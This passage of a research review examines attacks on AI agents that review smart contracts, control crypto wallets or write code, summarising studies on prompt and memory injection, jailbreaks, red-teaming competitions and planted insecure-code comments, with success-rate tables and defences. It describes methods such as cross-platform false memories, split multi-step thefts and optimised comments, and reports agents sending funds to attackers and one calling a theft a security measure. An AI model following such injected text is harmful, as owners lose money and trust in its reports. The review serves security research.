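A reviewer that sees source code can check a comment's claims against the code. Many of the flaws Thornton tested have a familiar form, such as a database query built by pasting in whatever the user typed. A comment can claim that the query is safe, but the reviewer can still see the dangerous line nearby. Peng and colleagues saw similar resistance when they tested the models that grade EVMbench reports. Given a description of the real flaw, GPT-5 accepted only four of 120 wrong reports that began with a false claim to be correct, and two newer models accepted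 only one each.

A drain may not have such a recognisable form, since honest contracts have owner-only functions too. Some relevant facts also aren't in the source. A comment might claim that the owner's address belongs to a multisig wallet whose payments take two days to go through, and nobody can confirm that without looking at the chain. Thornton's results are therefore more reassuring about comments that the code contradicts than about claims of who controls a contract after deployment.

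File size explains much of the gap between Thornton's results and Cloudflare's. Most contracts are much closer in length to Thornton's programs than to a 3 MB script. Nearly 90 per cent of the exploited contracts that David and colleagues collected were under 30,000 tokens, or very roughly 100 KB, and Cloudflare's models detected almost everything of that size. But length can matter even well below that. When David and colleagues replaced a Solidity contract's references to standard libraries with the full library code, the input grew from 1,714 to 8,770 tokens. GPT-4 then found two of 15 planted flaws instead of 12, while Claude found six instead of seven. The test covered only one contract and two models from 2023, so it can't estimate how current reviewers would do on long contracts, but it is a reason to test them.

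The programming language may also matter. Models have probably seen far more Python than Solidity in training. The commercial models Thornton tested found 98 per cent of injection flaws in Python but only 75 per cent of access-control flaws in Java, though the Java figure is based on just four programs. It may still be the more relevant figure, because a hidden drain also depends on who has permission to do what.

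Thornton and Cloudflare used fixed text that wasn't adapted to the reviewer. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report that adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against each of four vulnerability detectors for C and C++ code. Low success rates with fixed comments therefore don't show that a reviewer is safe if attackers have access to it.

### Analysing the code before the comments

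One defence is to have the model review the code without comments, and show it the comments only afterwards. Thornton tried a version of this by having each piece of code reviewed twice, once with comments and once without, and counting a flaw as found if either review caught it. Detection was 96.1 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for a single review of code with the main adversarial comments.

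That comparison overstates how well the defence works. The 96.1 per cent figure combines results for several kinds of comment, including those Thornton used only on the easier programs. Two reviews would also find more than one review would, even if comments had no effect, because the models' answers vary. A fair test would compare the method with two reviews of the same text and count the extra false alarms.

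The idea is still sound for contracts, as long as the first review has priority. The first review should carry out the outflow check, and the second should remove a finding only if the code justifies it. If the model can drop a finding because a comment sounds convincing, the first review adds little protection.

Cloudflare recommends deleting all code comments but didn't test the effect. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93 to 89 per cent when the comments were deleted. This is weak evidence of harm, because DeepSeek had also scored 89 per cent on the same code before any comments were added. Adversarial comments then raised its score to 93 per cent, a gain that Thornton found statistically insignificant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the deletion, and Perplexity's model scored one point lower.

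A better reason to keep comments is that a contradiction between them and the code is a useful warning. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, but the results from Susan and colleagues show how much some models depend on names. Reviewing the renamed version in addition to the original would be safer than discarding the original.

Guard instructions are easy to add and may help when the model can read the code well. When Thornton told the commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted, the number of flaws they newly missed because of the main adversarial comments fell from 14 to 4. A prompt that imposed a sequence of steps reduced it only to 10. Schefold found no average benefit on bytecode, which the models read poorly. Thornton's counts are small, and the tests used a fixed set of adversarial comments.

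### Scanners, smaller pieces and execution

Thornton's most successful defence gave the model a conventional scanner's findings to check. Detection was 96.9 per cent, but Thornton had already confirmed that scanners could detect every flaw in the test. A reviewer looking for a hidden drain can't expect such good hints. Susan and colleagues propose, but haven't yet tested, giving the model the scanner's map of the program instead, including the paths the code can take and how values move along them. That would suit contract review better, because the model could look for routes from deposits to the owner without relying on the scanner to recognise them as dangerous.

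Splitting a large project into smaller pieces should help with long inputs and with agents that stop after one finding. But a reviewer that reads each file separately can miss a theft that spans several files, and the thefts that the agents missed in Peng and colleagues' tests often involved more than one contract. It is better to group functions by the money they can move and the other functions they call. The reviewer can skip a standard library if a conventional program first confirms that it matches the published version exactly. Without that check, a malicious author could hide a change in the library.

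The system also has to handle reviews that fail. At 1,000 notices, some of Cloudflare's models returned garbled text or refused to answer. A program that blocks only scripts a model labels malicious will let a script through when the verdict is missing. A contract review system should instead withhold approval unless the reviewer returns a complete and valid answer.

Execution tests, which call the owner's functions on a private copy of the chain, are the least vulnerable to persuasive text because comments don't run. If these calls give the owner other people's deposits, the contract has a drain, regardless of its documentation.

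A failed test proves much less, especially if a language model designed it. Peng and colleagues gave five agents up to six hours each to reproduce 22 real thefts, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. Testing for an owner's drain is easier, since the tester can act as the owner on the private copy and doesn't need to invent an outsider's attack. But the test could still miss a drain that only works after a certain date, or once the owner changes a setting or replaces the code behind a proxy.

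## Experiments on agents that control a wallet

An agent that signs transactions acts on its own mistakes, whereas a reviewing agent's wrong verdict loses money only if someone relies on it. In CrAIBench, a benchmark of blockchain tasks, attacks that planted false memories succeeded in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model and its instructions. The same text placed in a file or web page almost never worked on the newest model tested. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In a 2026 test on simulated financial services, indirect attacks succeeded between 7 and 60 per cent of the time. None of the published examples from these tests involves an agent approving a malicious contract, so the evidence mostly concerns payments, trades and votes.

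### From request to signature

When a wallet's owner tells an agent to send two ether to a landlord, the software around the model first assembles the context, which includes the developer's instructions, the request, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes and anything the agent has looked up. The model then writes a tool call, which is short structured text that names an action and gives details such as the amount and the recipient's address. A separate program turns the call into a transaction, signs it with the wallet's private key and sends it to the network. The result goes back into the context, and often into memory, where it can affect later requests.

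Patlan and colleagues describe the agent's operation as a loop. At step t, the agent takes the sequence of actions a_t to which the model assigns the highest probability in the context c_t. The new context is c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t), where F stands for the effects of those actions. This is a simplification, since real systems often choose actions with some randomness. In this description, an attacker can succeed without taking over the agent, by making the harmful action the most probable one for a single step.

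False text can enter through the same channels as in contract review. For example, a stored note might contain a false new wallet address for the landlord. The signing program can check whether the address is valid, but not whether the wallet's owner meant to pay it.

ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that control a wallet, keeps the private key in add-on programs called plugins. The model sends instructions to the plugins but has no access to the key. In tests by Patlan and colleagues, this kept the key from leaking. But an attacker who gets the model to request a transfer can move funds without the key. The researchers estimated that ElizaOS agents managed more than $25 million in early 2025.

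### Attacks on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues gave an ElizaOS agent an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X, where its job was to post and answer replies. They then replied to it as a stranger and asked for 0.001 ether, writing as though the wallet were their own. The agent sent the ether, first on the test network Sepolia, where ether has no value, and then on the main Ethereum network with real money.

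Marking outside text as data and warning the model about harmful requests stopped this attack. But if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked the attacker's request. ElizaOS keeps one history for all users, conversations and platforms, so the earlier transfer made the new one look routine.

The researchers then sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord containing an invented record of earlier exchanges, followed by a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test ether to the researchers' address. An attacker on one platform could therefore steal a payment that someone had ordered on another, without contacting the victim.

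They also redirected a test payment by adding a false instruction directly to the database of an agent for Cosmos, another blockchain network. This attack is harder for an outsider, who must first break into the database, though many ElizaOS agents use databases hosted by online storage services.

These demonstrations establish that the attacks are possible, but not how often they work, because the researchers report individual transactions instead of success rates.

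### Measuring the attacks with CrAIBench

To estimate those rates, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, which has 166 simulated tasks and 685 attack cases. Most tasks take several steps, such as looking up how much ether the user last staked (locked up in return for rewards) and withdrawing the same amount. There are three groups of tasks:

- Chain tasks cover basic operations, including transfers, staking and moving tokens between networks.
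- Trading tasks include placing orders and supplying tokens to a trading pool.
- The remaining tasks involve NFTs, which are tokens for unique items, and votes in DAOs, organisations whose members make decisions through a blockchain.

The researchers tested the same core text as a prompt injection and as a memory injection. For prompt injection, they put it in material that the agent retrieved during the task and presented it as an important message from the user. For memory injection, they put it in a summary of past actions with a neutral introduction. They tested four models with three sets of standing instructions: a default prompt, a security prompt that warned against harmful instructions in memory or tool results, and a confirmation prompt that told the agent to get the user's explicit agreement before any transaction. All three also told the model to treat marked material as data.

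The table combines the published results for all 135 multi-step tasks and their 564 attack cases.

| Model | Instructions | Prompt injection ASR | Memory injection ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Default | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | Security | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | Confirmation | 18% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Default | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Security | 29% | 77% | 90% |
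| GPT-4o | Confirmation | 5% | 48% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Default | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Security | 13% | 64% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Confirmation | 13% | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Default | 2% | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Security | 1% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Confirmation | 1% | 40% | 75% |

The security prompt made prompt injection much less successful on GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5 without lowering success on ordinary tasks, but it had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini. It helped less against memory injection, which still succeeded in at least half the cases on every model.

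The results differ most between the two Claude models. With the default instructions, prompt injection succeeded 75 per cent of the time on Sonnet 3.5 and 2 per cent on Sonnet 3.7, while the success rate of memory injection fell only from 78 to 75 per cent. Sonnet 3.7 was much better than Sonnet 3.5 at ignoring instructions in retrieved material, but only slightly better at resisting memory injection.

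In one published transcript, a user asked GPT-4o, which was running with the security prompt, to buy twice as much ether as in their last trade. According to a false memory, the user's security policy required the agent to sell five ether first and pay the proceeds into a "safe" account. The agent made that sale, completed the purchase and reported both as successes, describing the theft as a security measure.

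### Why false memories worked better

Patlan and colleagues argue, plausibly, that models give more weight to their own history than to outside material, but their experiment changed more than the apparent source of the text. In the published transcript, the false memory is in a message labelled as coming from the user, directly after the request, while retrieved material is returned as a tool result. Vendors want their models to give user messages more authority than tool results, so the label could explain much of the difference. The false memory also reached the model every time, whereas a planted passage reaches the model only if the agent retrieves it.

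The result is still a serious warning for any agent that receives its memories this way. Delivering the same memories as tool results might make Sonnet 3.7 ignore them, which would be a simple fix, but the researchers don't report trying it.

A test of a web-browsing agent showed a similar pattern outside finance, though it used only nine tasks. Without defences, attacks to steal the user's personal details succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Security instructions and data markers stopped most of the prompt injections, but a single false memory still sometimes worked.

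### Asking the user to confirm

The confirmation prompt reduced memory injection the most, but GPT-4o then completed only 19 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Much of that drop probably comes from the test itself, because an agent that stops to ask a question can't finish unless someone answers, and CrAIBench doesn't appear to simulate a user who would. If a real owner were available to answer, the main drawback would be the interruptions.

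The lack of a user in the test may also make the defence look stronger than it is. An agent that stops counts as safe, but a real owner might then have signed the transaction without checking it.

Some false memories also included statements that the user had already approved the action and that no confirmation was necessary. On the NFT and voting tasks, memory injection succeeded against Sonnet 3.7 in 60 per cent of cases with the confirmation prompt and only 31 per cent with the security prompt. The attacker's text can override a confirmation rule in the prompt because both are part of the model's input. The signing program could enforce the same rule regardless of that input.

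### Training a model to reject false memories

Patlan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests to which they had added false memories. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and had GPT-4o write short chains of reasoning for the smaller model to learn from.

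On 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks, the number of successful attacks fell from 103 (85.1 per cent) to two (1.7 per cent). The model completed 87.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. Prompt-based defences stopped only about 30 per cent of the attacks on the same model.

This is the best result for any defence in the study, but the least tested. The training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, and nobody revised the attacks after training, as a real attacker would. The researchers didn't test the trained model on multi-step tasks, where it would have more opportunities to go wrong. Two successes in 121 attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

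Before fine-tuning, the study's model completed 44.6 per cent of the attacked tasks, while 85.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the researchers must have counted some tasks as completed even when the attack succeeded.

### Plain transfers and harmful contracts

All the ElizaOS attacks were plain transfers to an attacker's address. The published examples from CrAIBench are more varied and include sending the proceeds of a sale to the wrong account, turning a staking withdrawal into a deposit, changing a vote, and buying a token called PHISH instead of ether.

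Of these, only the PHISH purchase comes close to involving a malicious contract, because anyone who buys a token depends on the code that controls it. Even so, the attack gets the agent to buy a different token without misleading it about that token's code. Patlan and colleagues mention malicious contracts as a danger but show no attack in which the agent grants such a contract an allowance or signs a message for it.

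Defences that work for transfers may not work for contracts. A redirected payment contradicts the owner's request, so a conventional program could catch it by comparing the address in the request with the one in the transaction. But if the owner asks the agent to deposit tokens in a vault whose code hides a way to steal them, granting the allowance matches the request. The agent would have to review the contract itself, and could make the same mistakes as agents that review contracts. A direct test would be to ask a signing agent to deposit money in a malicious vault with a forged audit and in a harmless copy of the vault, and compare how often it signs for each.

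Attackers may not need to give an agent instructions if it trades based on social media sentiment. Patlan and colleagues describe how someone could use many fake accounts to praise a token, wait for the agent to buy it at an inflated price and then sell. They didn't test this attack either.

### Public competitions

CrAIBench uses attacks written in advance. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI instead invited the public to attack agents and adjust their attempts as they went. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on agents using 22 models. Participants tried to make the agents break rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke the rules at least once for every behaviour that participants targeted.

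Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an unauthorised payment, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, since the organisers label each published example as either direct or indirect. These rates are per session, and the success rate per attempt was about 3.4 per cent (62,000 of 1.8 million).

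The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the competition. A single query produced 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 queries, most agents had shown nearly all of them. These results assume an attacker who already has a library of proven attacks. Such a library is useful against many agents, because attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

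*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives no separate success rate for finance, though a few of the published settings involve money. In one, the participant plays the creator of a coin who plans a rug pull and wants the agent to advertise the coin by email. In another, a sales agent has to knowingly charge ten times the legal price for insulin.

One participant got the high price by falsely claiming that the insulin was ten times as concentrated. An automated judge accepted this, but the organisers considered that a mistake, because the claim had made the price seem fair to the agent. Excluding such cases makes sense when testing whether an agent will knowingly do wrong. A wallet test with the same rule would leave out many of the attacks that matter, since the owner loses the same amount whether or not the agent was deceived.

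A later competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier 27.1 per cent because they use a different denominator. The overall rate per attempt was 3.2 per cent, almost the same as in 2025, but the models and tasks had changed too much to tell whether agents had become safer.

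### Financial tasks in DTap

The best recent figures on agents that handle money come from DTap, a test platform by Chen and colleagues. It has a finance category and simulates services such as PayPal and the share-trading app Robinhood, but the researchers list no blockchain among its environments. The table gives results for the finance category, and "framework" in it means the software that runs the model and its tools.

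| Framework and model | Indirect ASR | Direct ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 94.9% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 96.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 26.0% | 92.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 37.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 30.5% | 96.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 51.5% | 97.7% |
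| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.8% | 68.0% | 92.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 22.0% | 95.1% |

Seven of the eight agents completed more than 92 per cent of ordinary tasks, yet the attacks succeeded against them at widely different rates, so an agent can resist these attacks and still do ordinary work. Some comparisons between models may be unfair, because the researchers tuned the attacks on a stand-in agent that used GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework. The attacks are therefore probably more effective against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in that framework than against Claude. AI companies have since released newer models.

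An agent's vulnerability depends on its framework as well as its model. Moving GPT-5.2 from the OpenAI framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 51.5 to 26.0 per cent and of indirect attacks from 40.4 to 26.2 per cent, while ordinary task success fell by about five points. Chen and colleagues suspect that one cause is the way frameworks group tool calls. OpenClaw makes one call at a time, so the model receives each result before it continues. The OpenAI and Google frameworks tend to send several calls together, and the model may flag a problem only after they have run, which would be too late on a blockchain.

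Chen and colleagues say that agents are more careful in financial settings. The averages support this for direct attacks, which succeeded about 32 per cent of the time in finance and 45 per cent across all categories. The difference is small for indirect attacks, which succeeded 34 per cent of the time in finance and 36 per cent overall.

An attack's success also depends on where the attacker puts the text. Across all categories, Gemini 3 Pro followed 26.7 per cent of attacks planted in ordinary material such as emails, but 63.4 per cent of those in tool descriptions. If the same holds for wallets, installing an untrusted price-lookup tool would be riskier than letting the agent read an untrusted web page.

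Some of the attacks in DTap split a theft into harmless-looking pieces. In one, an email adds a task to change the user's emergency contact, a chat message adds a task to pay a deposit to that contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work through the to-do list. The agent does each task in turn and pays the attacker. A filter that checks each message separately could easily miss this, and filters that look further back can also fail. Azarafrooz found that a detector with the full message log lost about half its recall when an attack was visible only across several sessions.

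### Why a low rate per attempt can still empty a wallet

An agent that strangers can message without limit has little protection even if each attack has only a 0.5 per cent chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 to have an even chance of succeeding at least once against the most robust model in the 2026 competition, and eight against the weakest. Participants made an average of about 21,000 attempts per model.

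The rate also averages over everyone's attempts, including careless ones and early drafts, so a skilled attacker can succeed more often. When agents share a memory between users, one success may redirect payments for many people until someone finds and deletes the false entry.

Failed attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. If a wallet holds $10,000 and each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of emptying it, the first message is worth $50 to the attacker on average. If better training cut the chance to 0.05 per cent, that message would still be worth $5, far more than it costs to post a reply.

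## Experiments on getting models to write unsafe code

A model can write unsafe code because its user asks for it, with or without a jailbreak. It can also do so while helping an honest developer, if an outsider has planted text in the files it reads. In tests on general-purpose programming languages, well-known jailbreaks often made harmful requests less successful, while planted comments raised the share of insecure code by tens of percentage points. There appear to be no published tests of either method on Solidity.

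### Flaws without an attacker

Models often write flawed contracts even when nobody is attacking them. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Hassan, 2026) started with 52 contracts that had known flaws. GPT-4.1 described what each contract was for, and a second model reworded the descriptions as an inexperienced developer might. This produced 34 prompts for contracts used in finance, voting, trading and similar areas. The prompts gave no guidance on how to write the contracts. Three models wrote contracts from the prompts ten times, and the scanner Slither checked the 1,033 results.

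A contract counted as vulnerable if Slither raised at least one alert of low severity or above. In the table, the number of contracts and the last two columns are calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Contracts | Vulnerable | Average length | High-severity alerts per 100 contracts | All alerts per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 354 | 47.4% | 33 lines | 7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 364 | 53.2% | 59 lines | 11 | 1.4 |
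| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 315 | over 75% | 222 lines | 5 | 0.8 |

Sonnet had the highest share of vulnerable contracts, but its contracts were almost seven times as long as GPT-4.1's. It had the fewest alerts per line and the fewest serious alerts per contract. About 80 per cent of all alerts were low severity, and Do and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

The prompts may also have raised the rates. One published example asks for a contract that pays refunds to a list of addresses and cancels the whole transaction if any payment fails. A single recipient can then block everyone else's refund by rejecting a payment, so a model may write the flaw just by following the prompt. But Slither misses some kinds of flaw, such as those that depend on manipulated market prices, so the true rate of exploitable contracts could be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

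### Counting an attack's effect

As with reviewing agents, an attack should be credited only with flaws beyond those that occur without it. If a share b of contracts is flawed without the attack and a share a is flawed with it, the attack raises the share by a − b. If the attack never makes a flawed contract sound, it spoils (a − b)/(1 − b) of the contracts that would otherwise have been sound.

Suppose a planted comment raised the share of GPT-4.1's contracts that Slither flags from 47.4 to 60 per cent. The increase would be 12.6 percentage points, or about 24 per cent of the contracts that Slither would not have flagged without the comment.

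A tester should count the flaw the attacker wanted separately from other flaws, because an attacker who plants a particular weakness knows what to look for once the contract is live but has to work to find an accidental one.

### Asking openly for harmful code

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, tested requests for harmful code on several coding agents, which write programs and can also run them. They used three sets of requests and scored each set differently:

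- RedCode-Exec has 810 requests for risky operations, such as deleting a sensitive file. The agent worked in an isolated copy of a computer, and a script checked whether the harm had occurred. Each result was a refusal, a failed execution or a success.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious programs from eight families of malware. A language model judged the answers.
- RMCbench contributed 182 more requests for malicious code, which the researchers scored by matching keywords.

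The table shows how the agent OpenCodeInterpreter responded to the RedCode-Exec requests. GCG, Advprompter, AmpleGCG, FlipAttack and AutoDAN are published jailbreak methods that rewrite a request or add text to it. The last column covers responses that were neither successes nor refusals.

| Form of the request | Harm achieved | Refused | Failed execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 55.5% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
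| GCG | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Advprompter | 46.4% | 14.6% | 39.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% | 32.6% | 26.3% |
| FlipAttack | 38.0% | 19.6% | 42.4% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

None of the five jailbreaks did better than asking directly. Guo and colleagues explain that a chatbot jailbreak succeeds if the model stops refusing, but a coding agent must also write working code, which the jailbreaks did nothing to ensure. The Advprompter result supports this explanation, since refusals hardly changed while failed executions rose by nine points. But AmpleGCG failed mostly because the agent refused more than twice as often. Some of its rewritten requests apparently looked more suspicious than the originals.

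Jailbreaks helped more when refusal was the main obstacle. OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90 per cent of the plain malware requests in RedCode-Gen. The GCG jailbreak cut refusals to 61 per cent and raised the success rate from 9 to 36 per cent. Another agent, ReAct, refused only 34 per cent of the same requests, and all five jailbreaks lowered its success rate.

The malware results are weaker evidence of real harm because nobody ran the programs. On RMCbench, successes and refusals add up to 100 per cent for every method, so the scoring seems to have counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Those successes could include malware that doesn't work.

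RedCodeAgent is a language-model agent that attacks other agents. It tries a request, reads the scorer's explanation of what went wrong, and either applies a jailbreak or rewrites the requested operation as different code with the same effect. It also saves successful attacks and consults them on later requests. On RedCode-Exec, it succeeded 17 percentage points more often than plain requests, and 91 per cent of its successes took four actions or fewer.

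Some of RedCodeAgent's advantage comes from having more attempts. With up to three rounds each, GCG rose to 59.1 per cent and Advprompter to 58.2 per cent, still well below RedCodeAgent. But the comparison doesn't include repeated plain requests, which would show how much repetition alone can achieve. Microsoft Research's summary of the work, *RedCodeAgent*, puts the average time per case at 121 seconds, compared with 36 for a plain request, which is a small delay for an attacker.

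The commercial coding assistant Cursor refused only 7 per cent of plain requests and carried out 63 per cent. RedCodeAgent raised the success rate to 73 per cent, so most of the risk was present without adversarial prompts. The MetaGPT system refused even less often, at 2.5 per cent, but carried out only 25 per cent of plain requests, so a low success rate doesn't imply that an agent tends to refuse them.

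A failed execution would protect people less if the user wanted a malicious contract. An agent that fails to delete a file has done no harm, but a user who receives a broken contract can test it on a private chain and ask for corrections. The refusal rate therefore matters more for contracts than these success rates suggest.

### Requests for malicious Solidity

The closest test in Solidity is in *Beyond Detection* (2026), which asked models to write contracts that attack flawed ones. This task belongs with the exploit-writing benchmarks. GPT-5.1 refused 51 per cent of the requests and succeeded on 34 per cent, or 69 per cent of those it didn't refuse. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 10 per cent of all requests and Gemini 3 Flash on 5 per cent.

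GPT-5.1 refused some kinds of request far more often than others, so a jailbreak that stopped every refusal wouldn't necessarily raise its overall success rate to 69 per cent. The model refused 23 of 31 requests involving reentrancy, the flaw behind the attack on The DAO, but only one of 15 involving arithmetic, possibly because reentrancy is a famous attack and arithmetic errors look like ordinary programming. If so, the model might rarely refuse to write a vault with a hidden drain, since the drain can consist of routine transfers and owner-only functions.

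No published study appears to have asked models to write contracts that steal from their depositors and counted the refusals. Models can write such contracts. Claude Opus helped Schefold write his deceptive test contracts, and Grok wrote two more. But his study tested reviewers, so it gives no refusal rate. A direct test could use plain requests, false claims of authorisation and requests split into harmless-looking parts, then run the resulting contracts on a private chain. For now, the evidence on jailbreaks comes from Python, C, C++ and Java code.

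### Insecure code for an honest developer

When an attacker manipulates the context, the developer wants secure code and the model has no obvious reason to refuse. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) ran 2,800 trials on four models from 2024 or earlier. The Python and JavaScript tasks could lead to any of five common weaknesses, such as passwords written directly into the code. A quarter of the trials used neutral prompts, and the rest added comments with explicit insecure instructions, hints that security didn't matter, or examples of insecure code.

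| Model | Insecure code, neutral prompt | Insecure code, manipulated context |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 2.0% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama | 12.0% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 40.0% |

Del Orbe and colleagues report an average increase from 3.5 to 37.4 per cent, a factor of 10.7. That average weights each model equally, although the two GPT models, which were the most affected, had far fewer trials. Weighting by trials gives an increase from about 5 to 31 per cent, a factor of roughly six.

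The published tables also disagree with each other. The 68.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo should match the average of its rates for the five weaknesses, but that average is 49.6 per cent. For GPT-4, the corresponding figures are 40.0 and 26.4 per cent. The study is good evidence that manipulated context can make these models write insecure code, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

Explicit instructions worked best, with an average success rate of 55 per cent across the models, compared with 31 per cent for insecure examples and 18 per cent for hints. The difference was largest for GPT-4, at 80 per cent for instructions and 10 per cent each for insecure examples and hints. Text placed just before the code to be written had a success rate of 62 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for text further away. The prompts were no longer than 512 tokens, so a comment buried in a large project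 might have less influence than these results suggest.

### An optimised comment

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-controlled evidence. Its attack, INSEC, adds one short comment above the point where the model will write. A program finds the comment by testing many candidates, randomly changing the best ones and keeping those that produce the most insecure code. The attack needs no access to the model's internals, and optimising a comment for one weakness on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct cost at most $5.80.

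The experiments covered 16 weaknesses in five languages, with 12 tasks for each weakness. Each task had a secure and an insecure solution. The researchers developed the comments on some tasks and measured the final results on others, generating 100 completions per task. A conventional scanner, set to look for the particular weakness, classified the completions, and a manual check found it 98 per cent accurate.

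On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the share of insecure completions rose from 22 to 73 per cent. Assuming the comments never made an insecure completion secure, about 65 per cent of the completions that would have been secure became insecure. The model's code still passed ordinary tests almost as often as before, but on the weakest models the pass rate fell by up to 22 per cent in relative terms. A developer who only checks whether the code works would therefore probably not notice the attack on the stronger models.

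INSEC assumes a more powerful attacker than someone who writes a misleading comment in a public contract. In the researchers' demonstration, a malicious plug-in on the developer's computer adds the attacker's comment to every request. Such a plug-in could do other damage, such as running commands with the user's permissions. However, comments optimised for two smaller models raised GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rate of unsafe code to 55 and 59 per cent, so an attacker doesn't need to optimise the comment on the exact model that the victim uses.

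Planted comments worked much better here than false comments did on the reviewers Thornton tested, probably because a model still writing the code has nothing to check a comment against.

### Newer models and unclear authority

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) reports even higher rates for ten open models of modest size. The models completed 700 small Python web applications in which a comment described an insecure operation. Between 77 and 92 per cent of the results had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2 to 5 per cent on 700 ordinary coding tasks.

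The researchers acknowledge that that gap overstates the comment's effect, because all the attacked programs passed user input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks offered little opportunity for a security flaw. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) uses a better controlled design that keeps the task and its tests fixed and changes only the text around them.

A more basic problem is that the task in the prompt was to complete the parts marked by these comments. The comment was often the only statement of what the program should do, so following it also meant following the user's request. This is a good test of whether a model will carry out an insecure instruction, but not of whether it can tell a developer's instruction from an outsider's. A fairer test would give the developer's request separately and put the attacker's comment in an imported file.

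Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that instruction training, which teaches a model to do what users ask, might explain why the GPT models were so easy to manipulate, though they didn't test this. Munir and colleagues compared three pairs of models from before and after such training, and found that the share of insecure code fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The training therefore didn't create the problem in these models, but it reduced it only slightly. The study didn't include any of the large commercial models.

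### Checking the code afterwards

Scanning the finished code catches only some of the insecure results. Munir and colleagues found that Bandit, a conventional scanner for Python, caught 21 per cent of them, a tool that traces user input through the program caught 32 per cent, and a language model caught 71 per cent. Together, the three missed about a fifth. The researchers determined which results were insecure using their own set of detectors, which included all three tools. When they excluded the tools under test from that set, the share missed rose to about a quarter.

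Del Orbe and colleagues checked the finished code and also searched the prompt for suspicious wording. Their system caught 89.1 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of harmless cases. The test cases were new to the system but came from the same experiment as the ones used to tune it. An attacker who knew which phrases the system looked for could use different ones.

Scanners may help even less with contracts. Slither already flags around half of the contracts that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 write, so a developer couldn't infer from one more alert that someone had planted a flaw. The developer would have to investigate every serious alert, whatever its cause, and test separately for code that drains funds in ways the scanner can't recognise.

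### Inserting flaws on purpose

Researchers also ask models to write flawed contracts for testing security tools. Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, tried to insert 49 types of flaw into 14 real Solidity contracts that had passed a security scan. One model judged which flaws could plausibly fit each contract. A second model then inserted the flaw, following a description and an example of it. The second model could alter only one function and couldn't add functions or stored variables.

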